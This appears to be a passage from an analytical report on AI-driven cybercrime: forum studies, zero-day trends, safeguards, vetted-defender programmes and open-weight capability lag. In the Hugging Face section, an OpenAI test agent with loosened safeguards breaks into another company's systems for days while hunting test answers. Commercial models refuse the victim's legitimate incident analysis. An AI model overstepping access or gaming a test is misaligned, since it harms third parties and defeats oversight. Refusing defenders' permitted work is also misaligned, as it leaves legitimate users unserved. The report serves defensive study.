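Check Point sells protection against attacks by AI, including products for securing AI agents, so it benefits when customers think the threat is large. This interest matters little for the number of consoles, which other researchers can count themselves, but more for the claims about autonomy, because outsiders cannot examine the ten databases. In the company's favour, it reported that the campaign earned $0, which makes the attackers look less impressive.

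Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (July 2026) makes the broader claim that AI-run intrusion "has spread from nation states to ordinary cyber criminals". The ten databases confirm that some ordinary criminals work this way, but a sample of ten careless operators can't show what proportion do.

### A security company that played the threat down

Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, writes in the foreword to its *2026 State of Security* (2026) that 2025 was "not a breakout year for AI-driven cyber operations". Its analysts reached that judgement by placing known examples of malware that uses AI on a maturity scale.

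Almost all of them fell within the first three levels, and they were mostly demonstrations, research projects or existing tools with some help from AI. Other people had placed one widely cited case, probably GTG-1002, at the fourth level, but the analysts considered that rating disputed and noted that the case still needed substantial human oversight. They thought that nobody had yet credibly shown an attack that AI truly orchestrated, and that criminals had the same trouble as lawful users in getting agents to work reliably.

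Recorded Future and Anthropic disagree about GTG-1002 partly because they apply different standards. Anthropic emphasized how much of the work Claude did, while Recorded Future focused on the decisions people still made. A scale designed for malicious software may also miss the most important kind of agent-run attack, since GTG-1002's framework was new but its tools were not.

The two companies largely agree on what most attackers were doing. Anthropic's banned users mainly wanted help writing and disguising malicious software, and seldom used Claude to move through a network. The sceptical view therefore describes the typical attacker in 2025 well. Recorded Future published it in February 2026, before the Jadepuffer and exploit_agent cases and the surge in ARTEX installations, so it is more useful as a baseline for those developments than as an argument against them.

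### What ordinary offenders write about AI

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre keeps more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels where people discuss cybercrime, which gives academic researchers a source that doesn't depend on providers or victims. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched this collection for words connected with AI and found 97,895 threads begun between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic and examined 3,203 of them in detail.

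They considered two possible futures. In the more extreme one, which they call the "Stand-Alone Complex", a single person buys or builds a system of agents that does most of a criminal gang's work. In the other, "vibercrime", coding assistants make individual criminals somewhat more productive and help some beginners get started, but the business of cybercrime stays the same.

Their findings were closer to the second, and in some ways fell short of it. AI had made the most difference to schemes that criminals had already automated, such as manipulating search results, running fake social-media accounts and some romance scams. Experienced programmers used chatbots to check for errors and look things up. Beginners got little from coding assistants, because they could already download ready-made scripts that worked.

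A laboratory study may find that AI gives novices a large uplift if it compares them with novices who have nothing. Novices on these forums already have scripts, guides and hackers for hire, so the uplift from AI is smaller. Hughes and colleagues add that newcomers value the forums' company and status, which no chatbot supplies, as much as the technical knowledge.

They were equally unimpressed by "Dark AI" chatbots, which sellers market to criminals as free of restrictions. Many people asked for free access to these products, but very few described doing anything useful with them. Hughes and colleagues cite an earlier study of 160 threads, which also found that offenders mostly tried to use mainstream models and seldom succeeded with special ones.

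As one way of choosing threads to read, they had a language model pick out discussions of coding with AI. It selected 2,603 threads, or 2.7% of the total, and about a fifth of those turned out to be irrelevant. The selected threads were longer and more detailed than the rest, but they were a badly misleading guide to the forums. Random samples revealed other uses of AI that were far more common and that the model had not picked out at all. A reader who knows only the cases that AI companies choose to publish is also seeing an unrepresentative selection.

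The forum study leaves out state hackers and serious organised crime, and a criminal with a profitable system has good reason not to describe it in public. Most importantly, the study measures how many people use AI, which can be very different from how many attacks involve it. The hacker whose agents tried more than 1,200 websites would be one person among many thousands in a forum study but would dominate a count of attacks, so agents could remain rare among criminals and still be involved in a large share of break-ins.

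Interest seems to have grown quickly since then. Hughes and colleagues later extended their sample to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. That is around 11,000 new threads a month, up from about 2,600, although some of the increase could come from changes in which forums the Centre collects. Mentions of Claude rose sharply in early 2026. The updated paper's abstract keeps the original conclusion that AI has so far caused little disruption in the technical parts of cybercrime. But even the extended sample ended before the ARTEX framework became popular, since fewer than ten new ARTEX consoles were appearing each week in August 2026.

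### Zero-days, patches and a flood of exploits

General attack statistics include every known attack, whether or not an agent carried it out. Compiling them therefore does not require identifying agents, but they cannot show how much of a change is due to AI.

Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of 11 earlier in the year and eight in 2025. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the August count, because if such flaws turned up independently at an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen only about once in 440 months.

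However, zero-days are not independent of one another. Attackers often need several for one break-in, so a single campaign can add more than one to the count, as the attack on PaperCut's print-management software did that month. August also stands out partly because it was the highest month, and one high month is weaker evidence than a sustained rise.

If the increase is real, AI is one of several possible explanations. Attackers may be finding more flaws with language models, as the students and their colleagues in GTG-10007 did. Defenders may be noticing more exploitation, possibly with AI of their own, which would raise the count because a zero-day is included only after somebody catches an attacker using it. Budgets may also have grown at well-funded groups, which found and bought zero-days long before models could help them.

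The delay between a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes should be more informative, because agents are good at comparing old and new code. Some recent delays are very short. The campaign against PaperCut's customers began four days after the flaws became public, and the Swiss NCSC now advises organisations to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. But averages of this delay are easy to misread because they normally include only flaws that somebody has already attacked. On 5 December 2026, a flaw patched in early October could have a recorded delay of nine weeks at most, since any slower attacks had not happened yet. Recent flaws therefore seem to be attacked sooner than older ones, even if attackers have not sped up.

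The figure also depends on the fastest attacker anyone noticed. One group with a system like exploit_agent could cut it from weeks to hours even if every other criminal took as long as before. That may be reason enough for defenders to hurry, but it is weak evidence that quick exploitation has become common.

Of these statistics, the number of published exploits probably has the clearest link to AI, but it is the weakest measure of harm. Google thinks AI probably wrote the hundreds of supposed exploits that followed October's two PHP patches. Counting them all would suggest a dramatic rise in attackers' abilities, but most were useless code that both defenders and criminals had to sort through. The few that worked could still do damage, but even a count of working exploits would not measure attacks, because security researchers publish exploits too.

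Counts can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Recorded Future identified 289 new ransomware variants in 2025, a third more than in 2024. Most came from leaked code and construction kits for older ransomware, and total ransom payments fell.

To isolate AI's effect on these trends, researchers could compare attacks on open-source programs with attacks on closed ones of similar popularity. Agents can compare the versions of a program before and after a patch most easily when the source code is public. If AI is driving the increase, attacks soon after a patch should therefore have grown faster for open-source programs, whereas better detection or more criminals should affect both kinds. The comparison would understate AI's role to the extent that agents can also reverse-engineer closed programs, as GTG-10007's did. Incident-response companies could measure that role more directly by recording,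 for every intrusion they investigate, whether they found signs of an agent, how many systems the attacker reached and how long it took. They would then know what share of their own cases involved agents, and whether those attacks did more damage than the ones people carried out by hand.

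## Access to models and the effect of safeguards on both sides

The attackers in these cases either rented models from companies that try to prevent misuse or ran open-weight models that no company supervises. Defenders have the same two options. Safeguards that hinder defenders more than attackers could give attackers an advantage even when neither side has a better model. The standard example is a July 2026 breach that commercial models refused to help the victim investigate.

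### The Hugging Face breach

An AI agent got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts open-weight models, and worked there for about four days without human direction. The security team first tried using commercial frontier models to help reconstruct what the agent had done. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that these were Claude Opus and Claude Fable. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the work meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

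The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The model helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days. Fortune (2026) reported that this drew even more attention than the break-in.

The attacker was an OpenAI system that the company was testing for hacking skills. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified it as a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and switched off the filters it applies to customers' requests. The models were looking for the answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might have. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

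Hugging Face described an "asymmetry problem" in which no usage policy bound the attacker while safeguards blocked the victim's own work. That was true in this case, but only because a laboratory had removed the restrictions from its own models, which nobody knew when Hugging Face wrote its description. No criminal could have rented the same system. OpenAI later tested its normal safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

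| Task | Model | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | GPT-5.6 Sol and an OpenAI prototype | Reduced for the test | Succeeded |
| Breaking in, judged afterwards | OpenAI's models | Normal | OpenAI believes the attack would have failed |
| Analysing the logs | Claude Opus and Fable | Normal | The safeguards blocked the work |
| Analysing the logs | GLM 5.2 on Hugging Face's machines | No provider's filters | Finished in hours |

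The second row is weaker evidence than the others because it is OpenAI's judgement of its own product. If that judgement is right, though, safeguards would have stopped the attack as well as the investigation, so the case does not show that safeguards favour attackers. The case also does not show how far an attacker with an open-weight model would have got against the same target, which is the comparison that matters most for crime.

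The case is better evidence about defenders, because the same team tried to analyse the same logs with different models. The commercial models refused, so it is unknown how well they would have done. The refusals did limited harm to Hugging Face. Its own AI-assisted monitoring had already detected the intrusion, and only the later analysis was delayed, though the company has not published by how long. Running GLM 5.2 in-house also kept stolen passwords and the attacker's data from leaving the company, which would have been a good reason to use it even without the refusals. Most victims, however, lack the hardware and staff that let Hugging Face run a large model at short notice.

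Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the breach for security chiefs, argues in an article for SANS, a security training institute, that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The post-mortem calls the breach the first publicly documented fully autonomous attack, four months before Google's analysts made a similar claim about exploit_agent. Google may have excluded the breach because nobody had meant to attack Hugging Face.

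OpenAI and Anthropic already had programmes for vetted defenders when Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, complained that no frontier provider offered incident responders a verified way past the safeguards (SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026)). Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme after the breach. Kelley's complaint applies better to organisations that have not enrolled when an attack begins.

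David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, went further and wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models readily perform. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he also cited a developer's claim that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. His argument is strong for tasks that a freely available model does equally well, because refusing those barely slows an attacker. It does not apply to tasks that only the strongest models can do. Hugging Face itself said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

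### What safeguards cost attackers

Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce the ability of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, to carry out harmful cyber tasks. This may explain why it found no such misuse of them between December 2025 and August 2026.

Attackers had little opportunity to misuse Mythos or Fable. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations and did not release Fable to the public until June 2026, so ordinary customers could use Fable for less than three months of the period. The absence of known misuse is encouraging, but it would mean more after a full year of public access.

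The weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models also have safeguards, but these did not stop the espionage and data theft that Anthropic described. Attackers often worked for weeks before Anthropic banned them. The safeguards on these models interrupted attackers more than they blocked them, forcing them to find new accounts and giving investigators a record of what they had done.

The best evidence that limits on access can hold is a Russian-speaking criminal's failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. This person, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, had previously stolen data from hotel-booking and financial technology platforms and in one case tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. GTG-50020 then broke into a test system at a company that sells AI services, stole its access to several providers' models, and attacked about thirty other AI companies in roughly four days,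 all without reaching the unreleased model. A criminal who could earn millions from extortion evidently thought a better model was worth this much trouble. The access stolen along the way was still valuable in itself.

### The trade in stolen AI accounts

Companies that build products on a hosted model identify themselves to the provider with an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a paid account. Many accidentally leave keys in mobile apps, websites or published code, where criminals search for them. Other criminals collect keys and login sessions during break-ins or with malicious software. They sell these to brokers, who supply resellers offering cheap access to well-known models. When the resellers use up one stolen account, they switch to another.

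According to Anthropic, an attacker can sell a stolen account, use it for computing that somebody else pays for, and use it as cover, because the activity looks to the provider like the legitimate owner's.

The hacktivist who attacked European political parties worked for a month using only stolen keys. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack a French retail chain and other organisations. The hacker whose agents tried more than 1,200 websites spent about $5,000 on models. If the hacker had used stolen keys, their owners would have paid instead. In the break-even formula, stolen access lowers both the cost of an attempt and the chance that investigators trace it to the attacker.

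Stealing an account doesn't by itself remove a model's safeguards, because the thief gets the same model as the owner, with the same training and filters, and the provider still receives every request. The thief does avoid the check on who the customer is. If the provider bans the account, the thief loses one key, while the owner may be left with a large bill and a blocked account.

Buyers of stolen access also take risks, since it is hard for criminals to find suppliers they can trust. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' own Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Some of the customers were probably just looking for a discount. Any criminals among them would have been planning attacks around a model they did not have, with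 no legal recourse against the seller.

The trade in stolen access to hosted models shows that many attackers still value these models even though open-weight ones are free to download. Hosted models may be better at the work, or attackers may prefer not to buy the hardware that a large open-weight model needs. The trade does not prove that safeguards force attackers to steal, since free computing would appeal to criminals even if providers accepted every customer.

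### Programmes for vetted defenders

Providers have tried to reduce the harm that safeguards do to defenders by verifying who the defenders are and then relaxing the safeguards for them. Anthropic and OpenAI began at very different scales. In April 2026 only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026)), while OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). By June Anthropic was expanding access to about 200 organisations in total, and the new ones came from 15 countries and included power and healthcare companies (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026)).

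Since October, defenders have also been able to apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, but the tier determines which safeguards Anthropic relaxes.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Most users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
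| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An independent researcher or volunteer maintainer can get first-tier access with an identity document and perhaps a live photograph. Red Team applicants must prove that they do red-team work professionally, for example with accreditations, credited discoveries or testers' certificates, and confirm that they carry out background checks. The US government helps review applications for the highest tier. Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data to monitor for misuse. Every tier forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline. Approval covers an organisation's own systems, but a security firm needs separate permission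 to use the model for clients.

OpenAI protects its hosted models by placing filters around them and training them to refuse some requests. Its Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters, and Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol retrained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version answered requests for advanced offensive work, such as combining several exploits.

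| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary customers | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests, so most of the refusals came from the model's own training. The test provides little evidence about how useful Blue is for its main purposes, which include investigating break-ins and checking patches. It also measures whether models comply with requests, not how well they carry them out. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits in one test, but worse at finding flaws and writing them up in another, partly because its reports were sometimes too short. Red therefore permits much more and is somewhat more capable on some tasks.

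That permission matters a great deal to some users. The technology chief of SpecterOps, the company that helped build AISI's newest test network, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete tasks that earlier models had failed to complete in weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose to publish this comment with the model's launch, so it probably describes one of the better results.

A cautious provider can also give defenders a model's results without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users instruct a model directly, and that users who receive only a finished patch or an alert can do much less harm. In August it began using Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes for a person to approve. This approach suits routine work that a product's designers can anticipate, but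 an investigator with unusual logs usually needs to ask questions that nobody planned for.

### Delay and exclusion

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA, the US government's cyberdefence agency, received full access to Mythos Preview only in June 2026, about two months after the first organisations did, and still had no clear guidance from the White House.

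That same month the Trump administration restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly over reported concerns that China could get hold of Mythos. As a result, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions. The letter's organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, said the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

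The signatories, who included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, argued that the move hurt defenders more than attackers (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)). Anthropic later found that nobody had used these models for malicious cyber activity, which supports the signatories' argument, at least in the short term. Attackers might still have found a way to misuse the models if access had stayed open. Mythos 5 was back in use by August.

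Ordinary applicants face smaller obstacles. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, but the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about four, so a victim who applied on the first day could spend half of a similar attack waiting. Anthropic admits that high demand is delaying Red Team reviews. A small testing firm registered for less than a year needs an accreditation or a credited discovery of its own to qualify. Safeguards may also still block work that an approved user's tier allows. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders had been getting frequent refusals from frontier models.

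Developers place tighter limits on stronger models. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it reserved the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers and acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate defensive work. It also warned that the safeguards might slow or stop tasks unrelated to security, including long-running agent tasks. A company building an accounting agent on such a model, for example, could lose work to a false alarm, a risk that users of open-weight models avoid.

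Cost can also keep defenders from using these models. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits. The subsidy should help with the price, but a small organisation still needs someone who can use the model and act on what it finds.

### Weaker models or monitored ones

An attacker can choose a strong model that refuses some requests and records everything, or a weaker one that does neither. A little arithmetic shows how the choice works. Suppose that a hosted model is able to do a share s of the steps in an attack but refuses a share r of them, while an open-weight model can do a share w and refuses nothing. The hosted model alone completes (1 − r)·s of the steps. An attacker who uses the hosted model where it agrees to help and the open-weight model elsewhere completes

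(1 − r)·s + r·w

In an example with invented values, the hosted model would complete 80% of the steps if it never refused (s), the open-weight model completes 50% (w), and the hosted model refuses 60% (r). The hosted model alone then completes 32% of the steps, and the two together complete 62%. The safeguards therefore reduce the share of steps this attacker completes by 18 percentage points, compared with 48 points if the attacker had only the hosted model. If the hosted model refused 98.5% of the steps, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's test of advanced requests, the combined figure would fall to about 50%.

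Safeguards on hosted models can push an attacker down to the level of the best open-weight model but not below it, so their value depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. The calculation assumes that hosted models refuse easy and hard steps equally often. Safeguards hinder attackers more than calculated if hosted models mostly refuse the hardest steps, where a weaker model struggles most, and less if attackers can disguise their requests.

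The formula leaves out the risk that the provider will identify the user. Anthropic, for example, learned enough about GTG-10007 to identify two of its members as students. A provider that knows this much can ban the users and inform the authorities. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with a provider. Spies have more to lose from exposure than most thieves, so they should be more willing to accept a weaker model to avoid it. OpenAI described a Chinese emphasis on locally run models, which fits this expectation. Some spies still accept the risk, as GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 did by using Claude.

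Unrestricted models are easy to find. SecureWorld reported that the security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose creators described them as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown sells protection against such threats. Downloads are also a poor measure of attacks, because one person or automated system may download a model many times, and many users want an unrestricted model for fiction or research.

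Defenders can combine models in the same way, as Hugging Face did when it fell back on GLM 5.2. In the invented example, a defender with no open-weight model ready would be left with 32%, because w would be zero. A vetted defender can do much better, because it gets most of the strong model's ability with few refusals. Monitoring poses little risk to such a defender, although it must trust the provider with sensitive data. Attackers cannot lawfully get vetted access, so the claim that they gain from having fewer constraints is weakest for organisations that enrolled for it before they needed help, and strongest for those that did not enrol and cannot run a capable model themselves.

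An attacker could still get the relaxed safeguards by stealing a vetted account, which is presumably why the programmes require unusually strict security from their members. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. Anthropic requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days, with stricter rules from 15 December. Such requirements would make it much harder for an attacker to use one stolen key for a month.

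Governments could also change the balance between attackers and legitimate developers by restricting open-weight models. In July the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, according to sources cited in Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*. A ban might slow the release of stronger models to everyone, but criminals could keep the copies they already have. Law-abiding companies would have to give up the kind of model that Hugging Face used when commercial models refused its requests.

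## How fast offensive capability spreads

Criminals can keep their copies of today's open-weight models, but those copies will soon be out of date, so what attackers can do a year from now depends more on how quickly newer capabilities reach them. Capability lag is the delay between a capability's appearance in the best models and its availability to others. It can mean the time until an ability found only in closed models, whose parameters are private, appears in a model that anyone can download, the time until other attackers adopt a method that one group pioneered, or the time between a demonstration by researchers and use in crime.

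A criminal may need months to find a profitable use for a model that a company can publish in an afternoon.

### How far open-weight models trail

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, testers usually find an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and count the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result that month. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from cybersecurity tests. The newest estimate comes from AISI's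 *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Tests | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | The Last Ones, a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
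| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Several cyber tests combined | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Between GPT-5.4, March 2026, and GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber index | 4–5 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Three new simulated networks | 4 months |

Epoch AI's own figure, given in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is higher. The difference seems to arise because Epoch AI counted back from October, when it made the comparison, instead of from GLM-5.3's release in August. The lag at release measures how quickly open-weight developers catch up, while the lag on a given day measures how old the best freely available capability is and grows by a month every month until a better open-weight model comes out.

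The estimates also vary with the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was five months behind on AISI's short tasks. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cyber work. CAISI (2026) judged it about eight months behind in overall ability, not only hacking. AISI gives more weight to its short tasks than to its few simulated networks, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up to them.

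A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability if the leading models have just improved sharply. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known browser flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's assessment. Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months before GLM-5.2, scored 57%.

How far Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lags behind the leading models depends on the standard of success. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model had completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But Kimi K3 reached only step 17 of 32 on average, while Mythos Preview had averaged 22 in April. It also never produced an exploit that gave full control in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, whereas the leading models did so in 20 on average.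 A criminal who can easily retry benefits as soon as a model succeeds occasionally, while someone with only one chance has to wait until a model succeeds reliably.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came much closer to a leading closed model. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed an attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5. Kimi also completed a harder version once, which Mythos 5 did not. These differences are too small to show which model is better. Neither model completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network. OpenAI's two Astra models, however, had beaten it in its first round of testing, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026).

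Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, a month after releasing the model. An attacker who wanted a private copy was therefore about five months behind Mythos 5, but still gained capability that most paying customers could not get, because Anthropic restricts access to Mythos.

### What a few months are worth

If capability doubles every D months and one model is L months behind another, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). The same lag therefore puts a model further behind when progress is faster. A six-month lag means a factor of 2 if capability doubles every six months, and a factor of 4 if it doubles every three.

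AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete doubles every eight months, and later revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The revised estimate covers the period since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first two rows of the table use these estimates, and the last row illustrates faster progress.

| Doubling time (D) | 4-month lag | 6-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
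|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 10.1 |

A shorter lag does not necessarily mean that open-weight models have come closer to the leading models in ability. If the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7 while the lag shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7, the leading models' advantage rose slightly, from a factor of 1.7–2.4 to 1.8–2.8. If the doubling time was 4.7 months throughout, the advantage fell from 2.4–4.4 to 1.8–2.8. The second calculation fits AISI's revised estimate better, because that estimate goes back to late 2024. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 improved faster than either rate, so the leading models may have regained some of their advantage.

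*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* finds that the task length at which recent models succeed half the time doubles every 5.7 months. GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, lagged the leading models by the same 5.7 months, so the leaders could handle tasks twice as long. When the researchers reran the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, with a larger computing allowance, its task length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That gain equals about ten months of progress at the same doubling time, well over GLM-5's lag, though part of it may come from having a second try.

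If open-weight models gain as much from extra computing as the leading models do, an attacker willing to pay for it could match the leaders' standard results. A better agent framework can also help open-weight models catch up. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that they trailed Claude Opus on harder programs, but a good framework closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1, which has the same base as GLM-5 but different later training, matched Opus throughout. Owners of closed models can also improve their frameworks and spend more on computing, so open-weight models would still lag if both sides made the same effort.

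### Why a constant lag does not hold attackers still

Suppose the best closed model can complete tasks that take an expert one hour, this length doubles every 4.7 months, and open-weight models stay six months behind. The best open-weight model can therefore complete tasks that take an expert about 25 minutes. A year later, the limits are 5.9 hours for the closed model and 2.4 hours for the open-weight one. The closed model is still ahead by the same factor, but attackers using the open-weight model can now complete tasks that no model could complete a year earlier.

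When a company does not improve its network's defences, an attacker's chance of breaking in depends on the attacker's own ability, not on whether a laboratory has released a stronger model. If breaking in takes an expert two hours, the open-weight model in this example cannot do it reliably today but will be able to in about 11 months, unless the defences improve. The factor between the models matters when attackers and defenders compete directly, for instance to find the same flaw first.

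AISI's December results fit this pattern. It concludes that the gap "has broadly held" while the capability of openly available models has risen.

The lag gives defenders time to prepare, but this helps only if they use it. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), written for Anthropic, says that models with similar abilities "have now arrived" and credits the company's restricted release of Mythos Preview with giving defenders a head start. But by November, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no fix.

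### Cheaper models and copied ones

Attackers benefit from falling prices even when models do not improve. In AISI's July tests, a full-length attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro was much weaker on the simulated network, but on short tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 always solved, it cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Criminals who run mass attacks would gain most from such low prices, because they pay for so many attempts.

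Martin reports that each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42. If that figure excludes failed runs, and failed runs cost the same, then a success rate of three in ten implies about $140 per success. Either amount is much less than the cost of a human team.

Developers can catch up faster through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has accused seven laboratories in China of distilling Claude since February 2026, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and Zhipu (Z.ai). Anthropic says people affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest operation, using the outputs of Claude Opus models to train Alibaba's Qwen models. At its peak, the operation involved nearly three million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 860 per account if all of them were active that day.

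Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports its figures with its own records. The same week, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI jointly accused Chinese AI companies of "systematic" distillation of American models. Their advisory supports the general accusation but does not confirm the figures for Alibaba.

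The number of exchanges used to distill a model is a poor guide to how much hacking skill it acquires. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind at exploits. One plausible reason is that Claude's safeguards block much exploit work, leaving few examples in its outputs to learn from. General programming and planning skills, which are also useful for hacking, would still carry over. Anthropic found one case of illicit distillation that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, so restricting access to the strongest models did not fully prevent copying.

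A laboratory can also train hacking skill directly. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, and the model then scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Exploits suit this kind of training because a program can check whether they work. Preventing distillation would therefore slow such developers but not stop them.

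Trends in the general lag do not suggest that distillation suddenly closed the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of the average lag at around three months, and Epoch AI puts it at four months since January 2026. It also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The lag might have grown without distillation, though, because the leaders were also speeding up.

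### From one group of attackers to others

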